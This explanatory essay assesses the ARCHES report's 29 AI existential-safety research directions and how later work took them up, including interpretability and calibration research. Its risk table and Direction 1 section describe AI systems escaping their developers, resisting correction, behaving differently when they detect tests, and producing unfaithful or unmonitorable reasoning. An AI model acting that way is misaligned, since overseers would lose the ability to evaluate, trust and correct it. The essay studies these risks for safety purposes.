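# Scoring the ARCHES research directions by human–AI delegation category

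## The ARCHES report: four kinds of delegation and twenty-nine research directions

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* is a 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on how AI researchers might direct their work to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. Critch and Krueger discuss 29 research directions, which they sort by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems take it on. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, a machine learning institute in Montreal. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020, but the text is dated 11 June.

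Critch and Krueger thought their report filled a gap left by earlier technical agendas. They compared it with five published between 2014 and 2018, including the widely read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues. None of the five discussed existential risk directly, and four did not directly address AI systems that serve several people at once. Critch and Krueger gave some reasons why existential risk had been left out. Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do, and the idea of extinction by AI had reached the public through science fiction, which put some academics off.

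ARCHES is for AI researchers who already had some interest in the problem and wanted to know where technical work might start. It does not try to prove that extinction by AI is likely, and it declines to rank the directions. It also expects other researchers to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction. Critch's page for ARCHES lists two aims, to show how many ways AI research bears on existential safety and to introduce the concept of "prepotent" AI. The page also warns that the report is very far from a final statement. Critch later said that writing and thinking about it took two years.

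### Extinction as the measure

ARCHES uses *existential safety* to mean preventing AI from causing human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines existential risk more broadly, to include some futures in which humanity survives but permanently falls far short of its potential. Critch and Krueger leave those futures out because people disagree about which of them are as bad as extinction, while nearly everyone agrees that extinction is bad and roughly what it is. In a follow-up post on AI research areas, Critch widened existential safety to cover any risk comparable to extinction in moral significance.

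Existential safety also differs from AI safety in the ordinary sense. Critch explained why in a podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. A listener's blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), quotes long passages of it. Critch recalled that people worried about extinction had started using "AI safety" as a euphemism, which led some of them to claim that keeping self-driving cars from crashing was not really AI safety. ARCHES treats the two as related but distinct. Some methods that stop cars from crashing may also work on far more powerful systems, while others may work only on today's machines and give engineers false confidence. Problems not usually classed as safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI systems have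 enough influence over the world.

### Why "delegation" and not "alignment"

Most researchers in the field call their problem *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to behave in accordance with the values of some person or institution. The word is clear enough for one person and one system, but Critch and Krueger avoid it as their organising idea because it becomes vague as soon as either number grows. If a system serves a thousand people who want different things, it is unclear which of them it should be aligned with. If a thousand systems serve a thousand owners, "aligned" could mean that each system suits its owner or that their combined effect suits everybody. In the interview, Critch gave the example of an economy full of obedient AI systems in which some people quickly become rich and others quickly become poor. People could debate endlessly whether that counts as aligned, but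 they can still ask whether the technology led to extinction.

*Delegation*, by contrast, just means that some humans want something done and give one or more AI systems responsibility for doing it. The term applies to any number of humans and AI systems. It also keeps the humans as the ones who act and answer for the result, so the argument does not depend on treating software as an agent with a point of view.

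ARCHES has four categories of delegation, always with the number of humans first:

- **Single/single:** one human stakeholder and one AI system. A woman has a software assistant manage her calendar.
- **Single/multi:** one stakeholder and several systems. A warehouse company runs a fleet of robots that must keep out of each other's way.
- **Multi/single:** several stakeholders and one system. The owners of the flats in a building share one program that controls the heating, and they disagree about the temperature.
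- **Multi/multi:** several stakeholders and several systems. Self-driving cars from rival manufacturers, each carrying its own passenger, meet at a junction.

A *stakeholder* can be a single person or an institution united enough that an AI system could treat it as one person, which is why the warehouse company belongs in the second category. AI systems are harder to count because one could describe the whole fleet of robots as a single machine. Critch and Krueger count units as separate when each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but comparatively slow connections to the others. They admit that describing the fleet either way can be useful.

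ARCHES distinguishes three human abilities within each category. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when the other two have failed. Critch and Krueger compare these to what a chief executive needs when she manages an employee. She must have some idea of how he works, explain what she wants, and be able to revoke his access to the building if he starts behaving erratically. Pulling the plug on a system could also be counted as an instruction, but they consider it at least a very special one, because its purpose is to override all the others.

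### Prepotent AI and nine types of risk

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would affect the Earth at least as much as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and no group of humans living at the time could stop or reverse those effects, even if all of them agreed that they should. Being able to change the transformation's direction slightly does not count as stopping it. Prepotence is a weaker starting point than *superintelligence*, which many earlier arguments about AI and extinction used and which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

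A system could become prepotent without being generally intelligent. It could outdo the world's scientists and engineers at research, or manipulate people into giving up control of what they own. It could also copy itself and consume resources faster than people can respond, much as a virus can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal. If a system becomes prepotent after its release, ARCHES treats that moment as the deployment of a prepotent system.

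*Misaligned prepotent AI*, or MPAI, is prepotent AI that humanity could not survive. Critch and Krueger connect prepotence to misalignment through what they call the human fragility argument. People need a narrow range of temperatures, a particular atmosphere, water and complicated food, and machines need none of this. Most large changes to the planet would therefore kill us, so a system that makes large, unstoppable changes is likely to be deadly unless its makers have worked hard to prevent it. Critch and Krueger do not claim to know how much work that would take.

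The definition has some odd consequences. It does not count a prepotent system as misaligned if the system keeps every human alive in miserable conditions, or if it leads humanity to extinction along a path where people could have saved themselves at every step but never did. ARCHES calls the second case potentially very important but sets it aside.

ARCHES then lists, in two tiers, ways a catastrophe might come about. The first tier has five types, each a way for MPAI to enter the world. They form a decision tree in which every case fits at least one type and takes the first that fits. The second tier consists of social conditions that make the first-tier types more likely, and ARCHES does not present it as complete.

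| Type | Name | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Uncoordinated MPAI development | No single team is mainly responsible for building the dangerous technology |
| 1b | Unrecognized prepotence | The developers do not see that their technology is, or will become, prepotent |
| 1c | Unrecognized misalignment | The developers do not see that humanity could not survive it |
| 1d | Involuntary MPAI deployment | The technology escapes, thieves release it, or it turns dangerous in use, against its developers' wishes |
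| 1e | Voluntary MPAI deployment | The developers permit the deployment, out of indifference, malice or confusion |
| 2a | Unsafe development races | Competing teams take risks with public safety in order to win |
| 2b | Economic displacement of humans | Machines take over so much of the economy that most people have no bargaining power left |
| 2c | Human enfeeblement | People grow mentally or physically weaker as AI systems do more for them |
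| 2d | Discourse impairment | Alarmism, party politics, secrecy or the taint of science fiction prevents sensible discussion of the risk |

Critch and Krueger tie most of their directions to particular entries in this list, so readers can check whether a piece of work addresses the intended danger. They offer no technical direction for Type 2d and suggest social science instead. They add four objectives for the directions that involve several stakeholders: to make it easier for diverse parties to govern AI together, to reduce racing by letting rivals share control of a system, to restrain the risks that any one party would take alone, and to build organisations or tools whose main purpose is to protect the public from existential threats.

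### The twenty-nine directions

| Category and ability | Direction | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single comprehension | 1. Transparency and explainability | Inspecting a system's inner workings and explaining its decisions |
| | 2. Calibrated confidence reports | Making a system's stated confidence match how often it is right |
| | 3. Formal verification for machine learning systems | Proving that a system is safe where testing alone is not enough |
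| | 4. AI-assisted deliberation | Helping people reach decisions they endorse on reflection |
| | 5. Predictive models of bounded rationality | Predicting which decisions are too hard for a given amount of computation |
| Single/single instruction | 6. Preference learning | Teaching a system to behave as a person would prefer |
| | 7. Human belief inference | Working out what people believe to be true |
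| | 8. Human cognitive models | Modelling attention, memory, planning and the like |
| Single/single control | 9. Generalizable shutdown and handoff methods | Stopping a system safely, or passing its task to someone else |
| | 10. Corrigibility | Ensuring that a system does not resist correction or shutdown |
| | 11. Deference to humans | Leaving some decisions to people even when the system rates its own judgement higher |
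| | 12. Generative models of open-source equilibria | Analysing strategic behaviour when one party can see inside another |
| Single/multi comprehension | 13. Rigorous coordination models | A mathematical theory of several agents pursuing one goal |
| | 14. Interpretable machine language | Making messages between AI systems readable to people |
| | 15. Relationship taxonomy and detection | Classifying how systems relate to each other, beyond "cooperative" and "competitive" |
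| | 16. Interpretable hierarchical reporting | A chain of command among systems, with reports that people can follow |
| Single/multi instruction | 17. Hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning | Letting systems in a hierarchy consult people at each level |
| | 18. Purpose inheritance | Ensuring that systems made by an AI system keep to its purpose |
| | 19. Human-compatible ethics learning | Deriving good conduct from principles such as loyalty or reciprocity |
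| | 20. Self-indication uncertainty | Making a system allow for the existence of copies of itself in other settings |
| Single/multi control | No numbered direction | |
| Multi/single comprehension | 21. Privacy for operating committees | Letting overseers discuss a system without its knowledge |
| Multi/single instruction | 22. Modeling human committee deliberation | Predicting what a committee would decide |
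| | 23. Moderating human belief disagreements | Helping stakeholders settle disputes about facts |
| | 24. Resolving planning disagreements | Finding plans that people accept while they still disagree |
| Multi/single control | 25. Shareable execution control | Giving each stakeholder a hold on some part of a system's operation |
| Multi/multi comprehension | 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Deciding what resources should bring a developer under outside oversight |
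| Multi/multi instruction | 27. Social contract learning | Teaching systems to respect the implicit terms on which a society runs |
| Multi/multi control | 28. Reimplementation security | Preventing individual parties from modifying systems in unsafe ways |
| | 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Finding stable arrangements that do not push humans out |

ARCHES lists 12 single/single directions, 8 single/multi, 5 multi/single and 4 multi/multi. Single/single has the most and multi/multi the fewest, even though Critch and Krueger thought a world of many people and many powerful systems would follow soon after the first success with one of each. This is partly because they put each direction in the earliest place where it is relevant, since they expected discoveries to flow from the simpler categories to the more complex ones, and from comprehension through instruction to control. Transparency,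 for instance, appears under single/single comprehension, although a committee needs it as much as a lone user does. Multi/single comprehension has just one entry because, in their view, nearly everything else in it reduces to helping one user at a time.

Critch and Krueger say they have no directions to propose for the control of several AI systems by one stakeholder, so the filing rule is not why that cell is empty. They describe problems in this category, such as shutdown procedures that are safe for one system but unsafe when applied to all of them together, and leave it to future researchers to propose directions.

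### The form of each entry

Nearly every direction has the same set of subheadings. A *social analogue* comes first, usually a short story about an office or a hospital. For calibrated confidence reports, the analogue is an investment salesman who promises a 99% chance of doubling the buyer's money and whose earlier promises of that kind came true 65% of the time. *Scenario-driven motivation* then connects the direction to the risk types or the objectives. Some directions instead have an *instrumental motivation*, meaning that they help other directions on the list. Under *actionability*, ARCHES cites existing work that a researcher could build on, with an apology for how much it leaves out.

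Under the last subheading, *consideration of side effects*, Critch and Krueger describe how success in the direction could make matters worse. This was unusual in computer science. They quote a 2018 appeal by computing researchers who wanted peer reviewers to require an account of negative as well as positive effects, and they hope to help make such accounts normal. They also warn that single/single research as a whole might encourage rivals to deploy sooner, make people dependent, set safety precedents that fail for stronger systems, or put products on the market before anyone understands how they interact.

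Some of the warnings for individual directions are specific enough to check against what has happened since. Under self-indication uncertainty, ARCHES warns that a system able to work out whether it is being tested could behave differently in real use, which would make the test worthless. Under capacity oversight criteria, it suggests that if regulators publish a limit on computing power, developers may settle just below it, as drivers do with speed limits. ARCHES stresses that these are possibilities, not forecasts, so a warning that has not come true is not a failed prediction. The warnings also vary considerably in length. Those for human belief inference include the risk that a system might absorb all of humanity's written knowledge or deceive its own makers, while the warning for corrigibility covers little beyond the usual danger of trusting a method that nobody has tested enough.

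## How to score a research direction, and why citation counts mislead

Scoring each of the 29 directions requires finding out three things. *Activity* is how much work people have done on the subject since 2020. *Lineage* is whether that work descends from ARCHES. *Fit* is whether the work addresses the problem Critch and Krueger stated, which is often narrower than the direction's name suggests.

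Fit is the hardest to judge. In the follow-up post on research areas, Critch separates "areas", topics on which groups of people already work and publish, from "directions" in which Critch would like those areas to move. The headings in ARCHES blur this distinction. "Preference learning", for example, names an area, and people can publish in it for years without moving it towards anything Critch and Krueger wanted. A fair judge has to read the motivation under each heading, where Critch and Krueger name the danger the work should reduce, and ask whether the later work would reduce it.

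The answers lead to one of four verdicts, by these steps:

1. If little or no later work fits the stated problem, the verdict is *dormant*, however busy the neighbouring field is.
2. If fitting work exists but began only after a quiet period following 2020, the verdict is *revived*.
3. If fitting work went on without such a gap and one can trace a debt to ARCHES, the verdict is *taken up*.
4. If the work went on at scale but under another programme's name and for that programme's aims, the verdict is *absorbed*.

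A verdict of "absorbed" needs a note on how much of the original problem the other programme covers, because the amount varies. Some directions also need two verdicts, one for the mathematics Critch and Krueger proposed and one for the worry that led them to propose it.

The best evidence that work descends from ARCHES is a citation of it where the author introduces the problem, or the author's own account of where the idea came from. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, and work published before ARCHES cannot descend from it. When there is no evidence either way, "absorbed" is the safer verdict for a direction many people work on. This default will sometimes give ARCHES too little credit, because people pick up ideas in conversation without recording the source, but the opposite default would credit it with a large part of machine learning.

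### Two directions scored

Direction 1 (transparency and explainability) scores very high on activity and very low on lineage. In 2020, Critch and Krueger called the field active and cited tools from 2015 and 2017 for visualising the inside of neural networks. Similar work has continued since. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites research from 2023 on sparse autoencoders, which break up a language model's internal activity into pieces that people can interpret. The paper also cites ARCHES, but on a different subject, the alignment of many systems with many people.

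Direction 1 scores lower on fit than the volume of work would suggest. Critch and Krueger wanted developers to understand a system well enough to establish, before releasing it, that it was not both prepotent and misaligned, but much explainability research has some other purpose. Critch and Krueger discuss a 2016 method that explains an image classifier's decisions in English, and they object that the explanations did not always match the procedure the classifier had used. A paper like that adds to the activity score but fails on fit. The provisional verdict for Direction 1 is *absorbed*, with partial fit.

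Direction 29 (human-compatible equilibria) is nearly the opposite case. Its goal is to find economic and social roles in which nobody would gain much by replacing the human with a machine. The nearest active field is *cooperative AI*, the study of how people and AI systems can work together when their interests differ. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) set out an agenda for the field six months after ARCHES. It distinguishes "vertical" coordination, where a machine serves a clear principal, from "horizontal" coordination among several principals whose preferences all count. It treats horizontal coordination as central to the field, and criticizes alignment work for giving too little priority to bargaining, trust and commitment.

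This sounds close to Direction 29, as does the account of cooperative AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which says that such work should make it easier to escape poor equilibria, either between humans and AI systems or among the systems themselves. The advanced research it describes would build agents that help strangers, return favours, and jointly restrain AI systems that seek power. But a group of AI systems could do all of that and still have no use for a slow human partner whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Critch and Krueger list this outcome as a side effect of Direction 29, since research on stable equilibria might produce populations of AI systems that cooperate very well with one another but badly with people. Activity in cooperative AI could therefore rise a great deal while the problem in Direction 29 stayed the same or got worse.

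*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) is about people losing influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, which is recognisably the danger Direction 29 was meant to address. The provisional verdict is therefore *revived* for the direction's concern and *dormant* for its mathematics.

A count of papers would rank Direction 1 far ahead of Direction 29, which accurately reflects how active each has been. It would not show that much of the literature on Direction 1 has some other purpose, or that the problem in Direction 29 reappeared under a new name.

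### What later works cite ARCHES for

A citation adds one to the count whether the citing author built on the work or mentioned it in passing. Researchers who study citations therefore look at the *function* of each one, meaning what the author uses the cited work for. For ARCHES, this means checking whether a later author cites a particular direction, the concept of prepotence, or just the report as a whole.

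*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) describes ARCHES in one sentence, in a section on related agendas, as an extensive commentary on safety research directions that also discusses safety with multiple stakeholders. The Google DeepMind paper cites ARCHES for the whole category of "multi-multi alignment" and then excludes such structural risks from its scope. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites ARCHES for the general question of what existential risks AI might bring, and for the advice that researchers should consider the side effects of many AI systems interacting.

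None of these three passages concerns a numbered direction or the idea of prepotence. Three is too few to estimate proportions from, and a paper on one narrow technical problem might well cite ARCHES more precisely than these wide-ranging ones do. Still, these are substantial works on AI risk, and a reader who saw only the citation count couldn't tell which of the 29 directions anyone had followed. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) also list ARCHES among their references, one of them in a very long bibliography, and each adds one to the count.

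*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a post on a personal blog, recommends the word "prepotent" along with "delegation" and "existential safety". It gives the three terms far more space than any of the academic passages above, but a citation count drawn from journals and conference papers would normally not include it.

Citations can also go to a later paper that restates an earlier idea. In 2023 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published a taxonomy of risks to society from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* matches its own subject to one of the taxonomy's categories, in which humans gradually hand over control because institutions compete to automate their internal work and then prefer to deal with other automated companies. Critch and Krueger had already described something similar under economic displacement, where a machine economy becomes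 self-sustaining and no one in particular is responsible for it. An author who wants to cite that idea can now choose a newer, shorter statement of it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, cites the 2023 taxonomy. An index credits that citation to the taxonomy, even if the line of thought began in ARCHES.

An index will also split the citation count for ARCHES between two versions unless it lists them as one work. The citation that Critch and Krueger suggest on the page for ARCHES describes it as a preprint on Critch's website, while other authors cite the copy on the preprint server arXiv. Any figure for ARCHES therefore needs a date and the name of the index.

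### Work that would have happened anyway

Even if every paper on transparency since 2020 had cited ARCHES, that would not show that ARCHES caused them to be written. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of the directions for other reasons. For example, a company would want to know why its model refuses loans, and a hospital would want reliable confidence scores, even without a report on human extinction.

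Most of the directions also had an existing literature, as ARCHES acknowledges. In the comparison with earlier agendas, Critch and Krueger say that Direction 3 (formal verification) addresses the "Verification" heading of a 2015 agenda by Russell and colleagues, and that Direction 6 (preference learning) addresses its "Validity" heading. A rise in preference learning papers after 2020 therefore continues an existing trend, and at most some change in its growth rate can be credited to ARCHES.

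To measure that change, we would need to know how many papers there would have been without ARCHES, which we can't observe. Citations are of limited help because they can overstate or understate influence. An author may finish the research and then look for respectable things to cite in the introduction, or add a reference because a reviewer asked for it. A student may also choose a thesis topic after hearing Critch on a podcast and cite only the technical papers that the thesis builds on. "Taken up" therefore means that a paper acknowledges a debt to ARCHES, whether or not it would have existed otherwise.

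If a topic had almost no literature in 2020 and later papers used the particular formulation in ARCHES, the match would probably not be a coincidence. Direction 29 offers such a test because ARCHES proposed an unusually specific next step, a mathematical model of a human and an AI system, each treated as a program, in which neither side would gain by swapping its program for another and the two could reason about each other without falling into an endless loop. If someone published that model, the idea very likely came from ARCHES. A new method for explaining image classifiers, however, tells us almost nothing about ARCHES's influence. Citation counts can mislead because ARCHES could have made the most difference in directions where few people were working, and those directions would generate the fewest citations.

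Critch says in the follow-up post that its views came mostly from writing ARCHES, so the connection is clear. But an author's later writing on the same subject is not much evidence of influence on other people.

### The same problem without the citation

The opposite error is to miss work that addresses the problems ARCHES raises without citing it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies what happens when several people each delegate to their own AI system and the systems then interact. This is almost exactly the multi/multi category, but the paper does not cite ARCHES.

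Their first example has two self-driving cars choosing between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 points on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other one does, because it gets 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes the beachfront, and 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes the motorway too. So both take the motorway and score 3 each. If they had split up, they would have scored 6 and 2, an average of 4.

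In this story each car is doing the best it can for itself. Sourbut and colleagues call the result a failure of *cooperation*, as distinct from a failure of *control*, in which a car does not act on its passenger's wishes. The passengers may want something else, such as a scenic drive. They divide both kinds of failure by whether the cause is what the agents want or how competent they are, and give a measure between 0 and 1 for each of the four. Any one measure can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on another. They also show that even if every system is perfectly aligned with its owner and perfectly competent on its own, the only equilibrium can leave the owners far worse off than necessary.

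Critch and Krueger made the same point in prose, arguing that solving single/single delegation would not be enough. A citation index cannot connect the two papers. But it would be just as wrong to infer from the word "delegation" that Sourbut and colleagues borrowed from ARCHES without saying so. They relate their setting to strategic delegation, which economists have studied since the 1980s, and to principal–agent economics. They also cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and an earlier alignment agenda that Critch co-wrote. Both teams could easily have taken the word from economics.

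It is harder to tell whether *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on ARCHES. The paper argues that "single-single" alignment is too narrow a goal because people want different and often conflicting things. Both the phrase and the argument are close to ARCHES. But the paper uses the term "alignment", which Critch and Krueger avoided, and refers readers to the cooperative AI literature, so the phrase may have come from ARCHES indirectly, through other work. Shared vocabulary of this kind is a reason to look for influence, but it is not enough to establish it.

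The delegation games paper also shows why one has to judge fit separately for each direction. It is an excellent match for the multi/multi category but a poor one for Direction 29. The basic model assumes that each person has exactly one agent and leaves every decision and action to it. Nothing can push these people out of the economy, because they receive a payoff whatever happens. Sourbut and colleagues suggest relaxing both assumptions in future work. Until someone does, the model can't show whether humans keep a role, which is the point of Direction 29.

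### What the index leaves out

Even a perfect list of citing papers would cover only part of what people have done about the 29 problems. Some directions need action from a legislature or a company. A law requiring developers to report to a regulator once they use more than a certain amount of computing power would address Direction 26 (capacity oversight criteria) more directly than most papers could, but a citation count would miss it because laws don't have bibliographies. Steps a company takes to stop its own engineers from copying a powerful model bear on Direction 28 (reimplementation security), but the company may have good reasons not to publish anything about them.

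Much of the discussion of extinction risk also takes place on forums. Critch's follow-up post appeared on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, and then on the Effective Altruism Forum. Academic papers sometimes cite such posts. The Google DeepMind paper lists Critch's 2021 post on how a world of many AI systems could fail beside ARCHES in its references. Whether a citation index includes such a reference depends on how it treats web pages.

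The citation count also doesn't separate the 29 directions, because ARCHES is one document with one entry. Sharing the total equally would give Direction 20 (self-indication uncertainty) as much credit as Direction 1, and weighting the shares by the size of each field would only measure field size. Dividing the total properly requires reading the sentences that cite ARCHES.

### The filing rule

Comparing the four categories is also difficult because ARCHES lists each direction only at the earliest place where it is relevant.

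Direction 25 (shareable execution control), which belongs to multi/single delegation, shows how this affects a score. Sharing control fails in practice if stakeholders who doubt the system keep switching off their parts. Critch and Krueger say that progress on transparency or better ways to settle disagreements might help. Suppose someone develops a tool that lets five governments inspect a system they share. The filing rule counts the tool towards Direction 1, under single/single, even though it serves several stakeholders.

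The same thing happens with the theory of programs that can read each other's code. Critch and Krueger place it under single/single control as Direction 12 (generative models of open-source equilibria), but they also use such results to explain how work on Direction 29 might begin. A new theorem in that theory raises the single/single score, although it may matter most in a world of many people and many machines.

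Single/single has 12 of the 29 headings, and the rule also assigns it work that is useful in other categories. A count of papers by category will therefore show that researchers favoured single/single problems, partly because of how ARCHES divides its headings. The bias is much smaller when each direction is scored separately and the scorer checks who the work was for before comparing categories.

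Assuming that all single/single research helps the later categories would be the wrong way to correct for this. Critch and Krueger distinguish the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. A breakthrough in getting one system to serve one person may well help researchers understand groups, but it may also bring on the premature releases they warned of. In that case it helps multi/multi research but harms the multi/multi world. An earlier result earns credit in the later categories only once work on committees or on groups of systems has demonstrably used it.

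### The case for counting anyway

Citation counts have one large advantage over the three questions: a scorer's bias has little room to affect them. Fit depends on a reader's view of what Critch and Krueger meant. Someone who wants ARCHES to look prophetic can interpret a direction loosely enough to cover much of machine learning, and someone who wants it to look irrelevant can insist on the exact wording. Direction 29 could be scored as revived or dormant, depending on which part the reader considers essential. Two people who look up a citation count in the same index on the same day will get the same number within a minute, whatever they think of the report.

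The citation count does give a rough minimum for how many authors thought ARCHES worth mentioning, and a comparison with other agendas of the same age would show whether that was unusual. Citations by year are more useful than a lifetime total because only a yearly series can reveal a "sleeping beauty", which is what people who study citations call a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. If citations of ARCHES rose after the gradual-disempowerment literature appeared in 2025, that would support a verdict of *revived* for some of its concerns, but someone would have to read the new papers to find out which.

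The list of works that cite ARCHES is more useful than the citation count. If academic researchers had taken up a direction and credited ARCHES, their papers should be on the list. If a search of the whole list found nothing on, say, Direction 21 (privacy for operating committees), that would be strong evidence against scoring it *taken up*. The direction could still be *absorbed* or *dormant*, and choosing between them would require looking for people who had worked on the problem without having heard of ARCHES.

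## Understanding a single AI system: transparency, calibration, verification and computational limits

ARCHES lists five directions for helping one person understand one AI system. Direction 4 (AI-assisted deliberation) aims to improve the person's reasoning, while the other four are about the system itself. Ideally, a developer would learn from those four, before release, how the system works, how likely it is to be safe, what can be proved about it, and how capable its computing resources could make it. Researchers were working on all four before 2020, so *absorbed* is a reasonable initial verdict for each, and it mainly remains to judge their fit.

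### Direction 1: transparency and explainability

Much of the explainability work available to Critch and Krueger was local. One 2016 method takes a single decision, such as a refused loan, and looks for the few facts about the applicant that would most affect the outcome if they changed slightly. This may help the applicant, but it describes how the system behaves near one case and doesn't examine the system's internal procedure.

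Later work studies the internal workings of language models. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries *features*, and many match something recognisable, such as a harmful request. A *circuit* is a part of the language model that carries out a procedure a person can follow.

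Researchers find circuits by drawing *attribution graphs*, which show how features affect one another and the output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the method. The researchers first replace some of the model's components with *transcoders*, networks that imitate those components but work through readable features. They then run one prompt and freeze the remaining nonlinear parts at the values they took on that prompt. This makes each feature's influence on later ones simple to calculate. Finally, the researchers delete the weak connections and interpret what is left. Because of the freezing, the graph holds only for inputs close to that prompt, so it is still a local explanation, though now of the internal process.

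In an experiment reported in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic used such methods to explain a drop in a model's accuracy. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the drop to the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. Features that register harm were interacting with a feature linked to refusal, and the heads put less weight on the correct answer as a result. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%.

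The intervention makes this convincing, because the researchers could not have worked out which feature to suppress from a merely plausible story about the model. They present the result as preliminary, and it concerns a small model and an artificial task. They also knew what behaviour they were looking for. Critch and Krueger wanted developers to rule out dangerous behaviour that nobody had yet seen, which is much harder.

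They also wanted explanations to be faithful. They argued that developers who reward a system for explanations people find convincing are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it is wrong. This matters more now that language models commonly write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a precise criterion for faithful reasoning, which is that the information in the prompt must reach the answer through the written reasoning. If the information can bypass that reasoning, the text may look sensible and still not represent the computation that produced the answer.

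Researchers test for shortcuts by adding a hint to the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that models often follow the hint without mentioning it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes other tests that insert a mistake into the reasoning or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the written reasoning. Some reasoning is "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after its answer is fixed.

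One reassuring finding in the same literature is that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A dangerous plan would presumably be hard enough to require written reasoning. But models can solve a growing range of problems without writing anything down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. It also reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

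*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces *natural language autoencoders*, which do not rely on the model's own account. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic explains that nobody can grade the description directly, because nobody knows in advance what an activation encodes. Training therefore rewards descriptions for carrying information, which is much closer to what Critch and Krueger asked for than rewarding them for pleasing a reader. This does not guarantee that every statement in a description is true, and the researchers checked their main findings by other means.

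They used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found internal signs that the model had identified some situations as tests, although its output did not mention this. ARCHES describes safety checks at this stage, when people are about to use a system.

The field has meanwhile lowered its ambitions. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks and now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes a similar change in another leading team. Researchers even disagree about the basic unit of explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue for going back to neurons, because in their samples a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

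A shortage of researchers does not explain these shortcomings. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart in this way. The verdict for Direction 1 remains *absorbed*, with partial fit. The fit has improved since 2020 because some of the work now goes into deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and conclude that it contains nothing dangerous.

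### Direction 2: calibrated confidence reports

A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a system states 90% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right, and states 60% confidence on another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 5 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of questions, which is 12.5 points here. Zero is perfect.

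A system can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. If it gets 35% of its answers right and claims 35% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews evidence that a language model's next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. *Post-training*, which uses example answers and human ratings to turn the model into an assistant, makes these probabilities significantly less reliable. One proposed explanation is that optimising for the answers people prefer concentrates probability on one answer at the expense of others that might be correct. Asking the model to state its confidence works better than using its probabilities, but the stated figures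 tend to be too high.

Researchers can correct much of a model's miscalibration. *BAS* (2026) tested models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and found calibration errors typically between 60 and 90 points. It then used questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a realistic figure, which reduced the error to low single digits. Further training can also help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration error fell from 38.3 to 4.9 points, while accuracy hardly changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model still made many mistakes but was much less confident in them.

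*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. After reinforcement learning that penalised poor calibration, a model's average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, although its success rate was 39.1% lower. The researchers got better results by first training the model on confidence targets based partly on how often it could solve each question.

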